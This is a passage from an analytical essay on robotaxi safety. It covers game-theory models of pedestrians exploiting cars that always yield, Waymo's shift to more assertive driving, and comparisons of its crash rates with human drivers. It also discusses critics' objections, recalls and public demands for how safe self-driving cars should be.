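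If the car keeps going with probability *q*, a pedestrian who crosses loses 10,000*q* seconds on average, while one who waits loses five. Crossing is therefore better whenever *q* is below 5/10,000, or one in 2,000. If everyone knows that the car always yields, *q* is zero and the pedestrian should cross every time.

Few pedestrians will step in front of a human driver and trust him to stop, because some drivers are drunk or not looking. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), his summary for planners, Millard-Ball imagines a city centre in 2050 where nearly every car is self-driving. People cross wherever they like, children play basketball in residential streets, and the cars are stuck. He doesn't think this is all bad. A city could put up fences and punish jaywalkers to keep the cars moving, or it could give the streets over to people on foot.

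This creates a problem for the proposal to remove human drivers. Suppose that one human driver in a hundred would fail to stop for someone who stepped out, that self-driving cars always stop, and that pedestrians cannot tell the two apart. If *s* is the share of self-driving cars, the chance that an approaching car won't stop is (1 − *s*)/100. With the numbers in the table, that risk is enough to deter pedestrians until *s* passes 95 percent. Careless human drivers therefore discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of self-driving cars, and a ban on human driving would remove that deterrent. The deterrent also disappears if pedestrians can recognise a self-driving car. The Drive notes that Millard-Ball's forecast depends on their being able to do so, and Waymo's taxis, with sensors on their roofs, are easy to spot.

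Self-driving cars can also get in each other's way. Millard-Ball suggests they might cut in front of one another, since each can rely on the other to brake. In December 2025, a video showed three Waymos stuck on a San Francisco street. According to *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025), one had lightly hit another that was apparently pulling out of a driveway, and the two were blocking the third.

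If always yielding invites exploitation, the car could sometimes refuse to yield. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) works out the best strategy for two road users who approach the same spot and can signal only by their positions. That strategy must include a nonzero chance of letting a collision happen. In the example above, one equilibrium has each side refusing to yield once in 2,000 encounters, so they collide once in four million. A fleet with a million such encounters a day would then hit somebody about every four days. A company is very unlikely to write that into its software, and a regulator is very unlikely to approve it.

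A milder threat might be enough. A car that comes uncomfortably close, or starts to roll while somebody is still in front of it, imposes a small penalty without touching anyone. One researcher suggested fitting the cars with small water pistols.

### Do people exploit cautious cars?

Researchers first tested the theory with board games and then in virtual reality, where a collision could not hurt the volunteers. In these studies people acted as if a collision mattered surprisingly little to them, perhaps because the settings were artificial. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, then ran the experiment with a real vehicle, a small one-seater limited to 0.2 metres per second, far below walking pace. They asked 27 volunteers to cross its path 20 times each, taking very short steps so that they moved slowly too.

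The vehicle followed a repeated version of the game of chicken, in which the pedestrian and the vehicle each choose to go slow or fast on every turn. The software works backwards from the possible endings to find the best probability for each choice. As the two get closer, the chance that either will yield on a given turn rises towards one half. Once one yields and the other doesn't, the one that didn't yield goes first.

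The volunteers behaved much as the model predicts. Hardly any had given way at four metres from the crossing point, but almost all had by the last stretch if the vehicle had not yielded first. The model fitted their behaviour best when it treated a "crash" as only as bad for them as losing three seconds. In real traffic, Soni and Fox would expect a crash to be as bad as losing millions of seconds. They suggest that the volunteers were avoiding an invasion of their personal space as well as a collision.

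Pedestrians won 57 percent of the contested moments, but this is a poor guide to who would win on a street, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which pushes the results towards an even split. The three emergency stops are more informative. A person on board could cut the power at any time, and in all three cases the volunteer admitted to testing that person on purpose and said they would not have been so aggressive without this safeguard. Millard-Ball predicts this behaviour when people are sure that a vehicle will stop, although three incidents in a slow-motion experiment are weak evidence.

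Reports from real streets are mixed. A reporter for Tech Brew (2023) took five Waymo rides in San Francisco that June and saw pedestrians and drivers keep well clear of the car. They seemed nervous about whether it would stop at a crossing and how it would handle a four-way stop. They were doing the opposite of exploiting the car, but most people had little experience with self-driving cars at the time.

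Waymos also do not always yield. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen of them driving past as he tried to use a marked crossing near his home in San Francisco. He would step onto the crossing and look at the car to see whether it would stop. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo answered that its cars look for signs that a person means to cross, such as forward motion, and may not stop if the cars alongside don't. Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk.

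This looks like a misunderstanding on both sides. Fowler had stopped to see what the car would do, but the software may treat a person who has stopped as one who is not crossing. Two people would probably have settled it with a glance or a wave. Drivers also use eye contact, hand gestures and headlight flashes to decide who goes first at junctions. A driverless car has nobody to give these signals, and its software has to interpret other people's.

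### Assertive driving and minor rule-breaking

Waymo has since made its cars drive more assertively. SFist reported in June 2025 that they had begun to roll forward at crossings when a pedestrian had nearly reached the other side, as impatient human drivers do, although this is technically against the rules. By December passengers had noticed that the cars hesitated less, passed closer to obstacles and overtook faster. Electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro hacia una mayor agresividad* (2025) reports that Waymo's product director, Chris Ludwick, confirmed the company had changed the programming to make the cars confident and assertive. It also mentions illegal U-turns, hard acceleration at pedestrian crossings and "California stops", in which a car slows at a stop sign without stopping.

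The chicken model explains why this could work. A pedestrian who is less sure that the car will wait has less reason to step out in front of it, and a car that moves off when people expect it to is less likely to be hit from behind. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of game-theory methods, also reports many studies in which software that models negotiation and reciprocity suited human drivers better at junctions without signals. However, some of the strongest results come from simulation, and the accounts of Waymo's new style are impressions from passengers and reporters, which don't show whether other road users now take advantage of the cars less often.

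Critics say that programming robotaxis to drive more assertively makes them less safe. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, calls the change bizarre because safety is one of the cars' main selling points. But some assertive driving is legal, such as edging forward at a junction to show that the car is about to go, or taking a reasonable gap without a long pause. Accelerating towards a crossing is harder to defend, because it puts pedestrians at greater risk to save passengers a few seconds.

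Engineers have argued since the mid-2010s about whether self-driving cars should break traffic rules as people do. A consultant to a Dutch government programme on automated vehicles proposed "naughty software" for situations in which many human drivers break the rules. Google said that its test cars would obey every rule but drive more aggressively. A team at Carnegie Mellon University debated the question and programmed its cars to obey the law.

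Some exceptions to traffic rules are easy to justify, such as crossing a solid line to avoid a collision or pulling over where it is normally prohibited so that an ambulance can pass. A human who makes such an exception may have to defend it to a judge. A company that programs the same exception into thousands of cars is in effect rewriting traffic law, which is a job for legislators. Legislators could publish a short list of permitted exceptions, which would let cars get past an obstruction without giving companies general permission to have them speed or roll through stop signs.

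In 2024 and 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, opened investigations into alleged traffic violations by Waymo (*Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*). Waymo also planned a voluntary software recall over how its cars behaved near school buses (EVMagz). These cases may be unrelated to the assertive programming, but they show that it matters which rules count as minor.

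### Lights and labels

Lights or screens on the outside of the car could replace some of the signals a human driver would give. Their effect depends on whether they show what the car is about to do or only that no human is driving.

A message such as "I am stopping for you" would have settled Fowler's encounters at the crossing. He could believe it, because the car would have nothing to gain by misleading him. Fox and colleagues suggest other forms of signalling to reduce the chance of collision in their model. "I am not stopping" is less useful. If people know that the car will brake for anyone who steps out, they can ignore the message, so it works only if the car sometimes does not stop.

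A label that only identifies the car as automated could make the car easier to exploit. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models the crossing decisions of a pedestrian who is unsure whether a human is driving. In the model, pedestrians hesitate if they think a human is driving but cross more boldly if they think the car is automated, because they rely on it to stop. The orange paint on Drive.ai's cars in Texas would have had this drawback, even if it also made people more cautious. But a driver who knows that the car ahead is automated may leave more room in case it waits longer than a human would.

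The label would therefore help drivers avoid misreading the car, but it would also make pedestrians more likely to take advantage of it. On present evidence, signals of the car's intentions are probably the better choice. When Tech Brew's reporter rode in Waymo's cars, the company was already planning features to inform people nearby.

### How people adapt

All these fixes depend on how people change their behaviour as they get used to the cars. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) surveyed the software that researchers use to simulate such traffic and found that few methods model how human drivers and self-driving cars adapt to each other. Most either treat every vehicle as human-driven or focus on the self-driving car and ignore how people respond to it. As self-driving cars become more common,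 human drivers may follow them more closely or cut into smaller gaps in front of them. No large set of recordings tracks such changes over time at different shares of self-driving cars.

Existing recordings show what people did around a car that drove in a particular way. Engineers need to know what the same people would have done if the car had driven differently, for instance if it had edged forward instead of waiting. Rahmani and colleagues suggest running controlled trials in which self-driving cars vary their behaviour and record how people react. Such trials would need care because they would test ordinary road users who had not volunteered.

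The main collections of recordings also cover only Singapore and a handful of American and European cities, so a model trained on them may fail in the dense traffic of South or Southeast Asia. Near-misses and erratic driving matter most for safety but are scarce in these recordings. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company's cars keep encountering situations they are not prepared for as it expands.

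The cars' behavior is also changing. Someone who learned in 2023 that a Waymo would hang back at a junction may have had to unlearn that by the end of 2025, and the next software update could change how it drives again.

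## What crash records from shared roads show

Waymo's cars have driven far enough among human drivers to test the four-step argument directly, and their crash rate is far lower than that of human drivers. If human drivers made traffic too dangerous for any machine, the two rates should be close, however well Waymo's cars drive.

Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, up from 170.7 million at the end of 2025. Rider-only miles are those driven with no human driver in the car, with or without a passenger. Waymo publishes the cars' crashes on a data hub and compares them with a human benchmark.

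| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag fired in the Waymo (or benchmark) car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These rates measure crash involvement, or *a* + *b* in the notation of the first section. They include crashes regardless of who started them and whether the injured person was in the Waymo, in another vehicle or on foot. The fleet had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

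### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They then make three choices that affect the result.

A self-driving fleet's crash rate counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so the human benchmark has to do the same. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the smaller number makes its cars look nearly twice as bad, relative to human drivers, as they are.

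Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that federal researchers estimate are not reported to police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

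Finally, they weight each area in the benchmark by the miles Waymo drives there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones and taxis spend more time in them.

Crash rates are higher late at night, but the method can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and the method can't separate them out because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Self-driving cars have therefore been compared with an always-attentive driver only in simulation.

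### A study by the insurers' institute

Waymo is not a neutral judge of its own cars, so a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, matters a good deal. To account for unreported crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, removed trivial crashes from the self-driving cars' record instead of adding missing ones to the human record.

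Federal rules required companies to report any contact that caused damage, however slight. The researchers merged duplicates among 1,692 such reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads or while a human was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. For the remaining 736, they read the written descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159. Of these, 89 involved Waymos, and 64 of the 89 happened with no human driver in the car.

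Those 64 crashes occurred over just under 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways, had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. For crashes with injuries, its rate was 81 percent lower, close to the hub's figure of 82 percent.

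The obvious weakness is that the researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, using company-written descriptions that were sometimes vague or partly blacked out. But only a large error would change the conclusion. The researchers set aside 308 driverless Waymo incidents as too minor, and Waymo would match the human rate only if about 139 of those, or 45 percent, had been serious enough to report. As a rough check, the incident reports mention police involvement in 68 percent of the crashes the researchers classed as reportable and 16 percent of those they dismissed.

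The study is not fully independent of Waymo, because it relies on Waymo's mileage figures and two of its authors had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this type. But it uses a different method and reaches a similar result.

The two sources agree less well city by city:

| City | Injury crashes per million miles, data hub: Waymo / human | Police-reportable crashes per million miles, IIHS: Waymo / human |
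|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 (−71%) | 1.10 / 4.63 (−76%) |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 (−90%) | 1.56 / 2.40 (−35%) |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 (−65%) | 1.16 / 4.01 (−71%) |
| Austin | 0.52 / 3.25 (−84%) | 3.60 / 3.48 (+3%) |
| Atlanta | 0.81 / 6.44 (−87%) | not studied |

The Austin result in the IIHS study rests on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, too few to mean much. In San Francisco, IIHS puts the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in that gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove almost entirely within the city. The 35 percent reduction based on the IIHS figure is therefore probably too low for the streets where Waymo drove. The 90 percent reduction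 based on Waymo's benchmark depends on Waymo having weighted those streets correctly.

### What human drivers still contribute

The hub sorts injury crashes by type, and the differences between types are large.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Sideswipes and lane changes | 68 | 12 | −82% |
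| Secondary (following another collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's overall rate implies about 182 injury crashes, so nearly half were front-to-rear, compared with only about a sixth in the human benchmark. A car at a junction can wait, look again or brake when somebody runs the light, but it can do much less about a driver behind who follows too closely.

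Teoh and colleagues found that, in two-vehicle crashes, Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle twice in 50 million miles, 91 percent less often than human drivers do. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymos 13 times, 40 percent less often than they run into each other. The interval for the ratio of those two rates goes from 0.35 to 1.03, so the true reduction could be as large as 65 percent, or there could be none.

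Individual cases show how little a self-driving car can do to avoid being hit by a human driver. In Denver in August 2026, a driver hit a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian, and police cited the driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). Two months earlier, in Scottsdale, Arizona, an SUV crossed two lanes at high speed just before 3 a.m. and struck a Waymo waiting at a red light (Waymo's report to the regulator, reproduced in The Machine Record, *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). In Atlanta that October, a speeding car hit an SUV, bounced off the kerb and ran into a Waymo that had stopped to let it pass (also from The Machine Record).

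Outside reviewers have found the same pattern in the more serious crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and reports how many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Understanding AI's earlier review of 45 crashes, *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, says that arguably the clearest case against the company was a mechanical failure in Austin, where a Waymo's front wheel came off and the passenger suffered a minor injury.

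### How much could removing human drivers gain?

The IIHS study can be used to put a limit on how much removing human drivers would have lowered Waymo's crash rate. The researchers judged whether the Waymo was the main contributor to each of the 64 crashes, answering "yes" for five, "maybe" for five and "no" for 54. If removing human drivers had prevented all 54 and caused no new crashes, the remaining ten would give a rate of 10/49.96, or 0.20 per million miles, about 95 percent below the human rate of 4.06.

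So the reduction would rise from 68 percent to 95 percent at best. That would remove more than four-fifths of Waymo's remaining crashes, but Waymo has already achieved most of the improvement over human driving on roads shared with human drivers.

The true gain would probably be smaller. Some of the 54 crashes may have involved pedestrians or cyclists, who would still be on the roads. The replacement cars would also make mistakes. If every car in a city were a Waymo, a crash between two of them would count twice, so ten crashes caused by Waymo errors could produce a rate of up to 0.40, 90 percent below the human rate. A car that is not the main contributor to a crash may still have helped cause it, for example by hesitating.

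Ten crashes is also a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.37 per million miles, or 91 to 98 percent below the human rate. Insurance records offer some support for a low rate. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, that looked at liability claims, which depend largely on fault. Injury claims were 92 percent lower than for human drivers in general and 90 percent lower than for drivers of recent car models.

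Waymo's cars had 54 crashes in 49.96 million miles in which Waymo was not the main contributor. That is 1.08 per million miles, about 27 percent of the human rate. The unavoidable floor *b*₀ cannot be higher than this, since a better car might have avoided some of these crashes. The four-step argument requires *b*₀ to exceed *kh*, the highest crash rate the public will tolerate, so it can succeed only if *k* is below 0.27, meaning that the public insists on a cut of more than 73 percent in crashes.

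For injuries, the hub gives a stricter limit that doesn't depend on who was to blame. Waymo's injury crashes occur at 18 percent of the human rate, and its serious injury crashes at 5 percent, so those caused by human drivers can't exceed these rates. Serious crashes would therefore support limiting human driving or equipping the road only if the public found a 95 percent reduction inadequate.

### Objections to the comparison

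In January 2026, before the IIHS study appeared, David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, collected the doubts of several independent researchers in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026). *We Absolutely Do Know That Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) replied that the evidence already showed an 80 to 90 percent lower risk of serious crashes, and accused him of evading the data.

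Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased analysis and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo pointed to the crash and location files that anyone can download from its hub. The IIHS study has since provided much of the missing outside analysis, but not the controlled experiments Liu wanted.

Liu also objected that the cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. The objection has some merit. In the IIHS study, 48 percent of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. The human record therefore includes fast suburban roads where Waymo seldom went and where a crash is likely to do more harm. Waymo's weighting by location partly corrects for this, but the IIHS comparison has no such weighting. Both sources leave out freeways,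 so neither can support any claim about them.

The engineer Phil Koopman raised the issue of empty cars, which have nobody inside to hurt and account for about half of Waymo's mileage in California. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymos in their sample were empty. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent when somebody was on board. Empty cars therefore lower the injury rate, but they cannot explain most of the gap. Airbags fire whether or not anybody is in the seat, and airbag crashes fell by 82 percent, the same as injury crashes. Injuries to pedestrians, who are outside the car in any case, fell even more.

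Software updates are a harder problem. The hub pools every version of the software since the service began, and a bad update could make past mileage a poor guide to how safe the cars will be next week. Koopman wants companies to restart the mileage count after each major change. Waymo replies that it tests every major release, and that splitting the mileage would leave too few crashes to analyse. In the IIHS study, the rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but this offers limited reassurance because a yearly average could easily hide a bad month.

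Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that nobody can judge the cars without knowing how often remote staff help them. Waymo responds that an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited its remote assistance and found that it followed industry practice. Remote help doesn't change the crash count, but it means the count measures the car and its remote staff together. If a larger fleet had less help per car, its crash record might be worse.

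Waymo's hub counts crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, so critics who attack the company's statistics for leaving out these crashes seem to be wrong. The notes to *Autonomously Unsafe* (2026), a podcast from the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, mention this criticism.

Zipper's strongest point is that more driving could cancel out the benefit of safer cars. If self-driving cars were 20 percent safer per mile but people drove 30 percent more, crashes would rise by 4 percent, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. This is correct, and it would matter for a car that was only slightly safer than a human driver. At Waymo's current rate of 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, however, more than five self-driving miles would have to replace each human-driven mile before injury crashes rose. With the 68 percent reduction in all crashes from the IIHS study, the figure is about three. Waymo puts the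 break-even at an increase of just over 80 percent in total driving, which is too low if the new miles replace human driving. But if people left trains and buses for robotaxis, the extra miles would replace travel that is much safer than human driving, and the margin would shrink.

### Too few miles to settle the death rate

Deaths are so rare per mile that even this fleet has not driven far enough to measure its death rate. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out the calculation in a 2016 study. If people die at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*r*. American drivers have roughly one death per 80 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was lower than theirs.

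Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. By a simple approximation, a fleet would need to drive roughly six billion miles to detect a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers. RAND concluded that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. No fleet was then close to the lower end of that range. Waymo's fleet has now reached the lower end, but people have died in crashes involving its cars.

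By the time of Zipper's article, there had been two such crashes in 127 million miles. That was unremarkable by the IIHS data, in which human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles off the freeways, or once every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about three. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that Waymo's rate was higher than the national rate of one death per 80 million miles, but the IIHS comparison is fairer. The national figure counts each death once, over the miles of every vehicle on the road, while Waymo's figure counts any fatal crash that one of its cars was in.

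By June 2026, the expected number had risen to six, and Waymo still appears to have had only two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would do at least that well about 6 percent of the time, so the record is encouraging but not proof. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will need about two billion miles. Waymo would reach that in about 2035 at its early 2026 pace, but its planned fleet of 20,000 cars could reach it within a few years.

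No investigation has shown that a driverless Waymo caused any of these deaths. The first crash was in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, when a Tesla doing about 95 miles an hour hit several cars stopped at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a 27-year-old man. Humanoid Liability, a site that tracks such incidents, says police arrested the Tesla's driver for vehicular manslaughter. The second crash was in Tempe, Arizona. Zipper writes that Waymo was not directly responsible for either of these two crashes. The third was in Dallas in August 2026, when a car struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Reyes Law, a Texas law firm with an interest in such cases, also counts three fatal crashes up to that month and finds nothing in the records establishing that a Waymo caused a death.

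The four-step argument is most persuasive for these crashes, because no improvement to a car stopped at a red light will protect it from a Tesla going 95 miles an hour. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reports that police were still investigating a more recent crash, in November 2026, that involved two Waymos and left one person with life-threatening injuries.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

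None of this evidence applies to other companies. Federal rules require operators to report their crashes but not their mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo voluntarily reports its mileage. Teoh and colleagues identified 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles and 50 involving vehicles from Cruise, a General Motors company that closed after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Without mileage, nobody can convert these counts into crash rates.

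The Cruise crashes suggest that companies differ. The researchers judged that the car was or might have been the main contributor in 22 percent of Cruise's driverless crashes, compared with 16 percent of Waymo's. Those shares represent only nine and ten crashes respectively, so the difference may be due to chance. An IIHS spokesman told Zipper that there was too little data to draw any conclusion about Tesla or Zoox. Reports of deaths in Teslas often concern the company's driver-assistance systems and have little bearing on driverless cars.

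American crash-reporting rules do not cover Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide's operations in China. Waymo's strong record shows that a self-driving car can be much safer than a human driver in mixed traffic, but it is not evidence that the other three companies' cars are safer.

### Failures that human drivers do not explain

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, which American traffic law forbids. These failures were among Waymo's worst, and they had nothing to do with the unpredictability of other drivers. Waymo issued a voluntary recall in December 2025 to correct the problem, but *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports further incidents afterwards. Cummings suggested that a flawed update might have been the cause, and Waymo did not address this directly.

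A Waymo also struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, opened an inquiry. The important question in such a case is whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school, where a careful driver expects children to run out, and it would matter just as much on a road without human drivers.

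Crash statistics miss many failures that don't involve a collision. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymos stopped at junctions where the signals were out, blocking traffic. In March 2026, a Waymo held up an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Others have driven into flood water or through an active police scene. Liu estimates that about 95 percent of self-driving cars' crashes and forced disengagements happen in situations that would be routine for a human.

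Roadworks have caused the most trouble. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The problem continued after the recall, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site had involved no collisions or injuries.

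The company then stopped freeway driving everywhere. It had been using freeways in five areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), and this was its second halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). This does not affect the rates on the data hub, which covers only surface streets.

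In 2016, Andrew Ng warned about roadworks and police directing traffic. An up-to-date feed of lane closures, like the one he proposed, might have kept the three cars out of the closure on Highway 101, but a ban on human driving would not have.

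## How safe the public wants self-driving cars to be, and whom it blames

The third step of the argument is that society will not accept the crashes that remain when self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. In the notation of the first section, the public tolerates a crash rate of up to *kh*, where *h* is the human benchmark. *k* cannot be calculated from crash records, so psychologists have tried to measure it by asking people. The people asked set demanding standards, but Waymo's cars already meet some of them.

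### What people ask for

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans in three studies how safe they want self-driving cars to be. In the first, 1,745 people from a nationally representative sample answered the key questions. Half imagined that Uber and Lyft offered self-driving cars, and the other half imagined that the companies published safety data on each human driver. Everyone then used a slider to set the lowest level of safety at which they would accept a ride, from 0 (as many accidents as the average driver has) to 100 (no accidents).

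Only 11 percent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver. RAND researchers had estimated that releasing the cars at that level of safety, rather than waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years, but the number would be far smaller if hardly anyone rode in them.

The same people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 percent. IIHS later measured 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes for Waymo, so the typical respondent claimed to drive about as safely as a Waymo does. Among people who thought they were at least 75 percent safer than average, the odds of accepting a self-driving car at that level of safety were less than a quarter of other people's.

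The slider didn't let respondents rate themselves as worse than average, and a few terrible drivers can pull the average down so far that most people really are better than it. The second study therefore asked 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76 percent, whereas accurate answers from a representative sample would have a median of about 50 percent. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question about self-driving cars, because it explained what "10% safer" would mean for a person's lifetime risk of dying, while the answer scale asked how many drivers the car should be safer than.

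The third study tested whether people would accept a less safe self-driving car if they thought less highly of their own driving. Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves. These participants then rated their own driving lower, at the 61st percentile on average instead of the 73rd, and demanded less safety from a human driver, but their demands on a self-driving car did not measurably change. Overall, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers, compared with 68 percent for a human driver. Confidence in one's own driving is therefore associated with higher demands on self-driving cars but may not cause them. The timing may also have affected the answers, because the team recruited these participants in May 2018, two months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

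### Demands compared with Waymo's record

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, measured the demand without asking anyone to name a multiple. They used answers from 549 people in South Korea and 499 in China, whom interviewers had approached in places such as parks, shopping malls and bus stations. The Chinese answers came from an earlier survey by Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*

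Each person rated a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, as acceptable or not. Some rated them for traffic with human drivers and the rest for self-driving traffic. In each group, the share of people who accepted a risk fell steadily with the logarithm of its frequency. The researchers fitted a line to each group's answers and used it to estimate the risk that a given share would accept. Half of the Koreans, for example, accepted one death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, but only about one per 450,000 from self-driving cars, a ratio of 4.5. The demands in the table are averages of such ratios over acceptance rates from 30 to 80 percent. The last column shows how far Waymo's rates are below those of human drivers.

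| Harm | South Koreans want | Chinese want | Waymo achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 times safer | 3.5 times safer | 3.2 (all police-reportable crashes) |
| Injury | 4.0 times safer | 2.4 times safer | 5.6 |
| Death | 5.5 times safer | 4.7 times safer | about 3 (two fatal crashes, six expected) |

Waymo's cars exceed the level of safety the public wants on injuries but fall slightly short on property damage. Their figure for deaths is based on too few crashes to be reliable.

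The four-step argument requires the unavoidable crashes alone to exceed what people tolerate, because any other shortfall can disappear as the cars improve. It fails for injuries, since the demands put *k* at 0.25 in South Korea and 0.42 in China, while all of Waymo's injury crashes together come to only 0.18 of the human rate. For property damage, *k* is about 0.29, and crashes in which Waymo was not the main contributor run at 0.27 of the human rate. That is close, but a better car would avoid some of those crashes. Nobody can yet say whether the argument holds for deaths.

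This comparison is rough because it applies the views of passers-by in two Asian countries to an American fleet, and because people find very small probabilities hard to judge. The answers also look much stricter when compared with actual road deaths. South Korea's real death rate was 38 times what half of the respondents there would accept from self-driving cars, and China's was 376 times. No self-driving fleet has shown anything near that level of safety. The real death rate was also higher than what half of the respondents called acceptable for human drivers, by a factor of about 8 in South Korea and 90 in China. People in both countries drive anyway, so they evidently live with some risks that they call unacceptable in a survey.

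Liu and colleagues checked the result on 120 young Koreans, who imagined a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. The participants found its risk as acceptable as another group had found that of an ordinary taxi. They were also about as willing to ride in it (5.6 on a ten-point scale against 6.0, a difference that could be due to chance), even though they felt more fear and dread (5.4 against 3.5).

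### Trust has not followed the record

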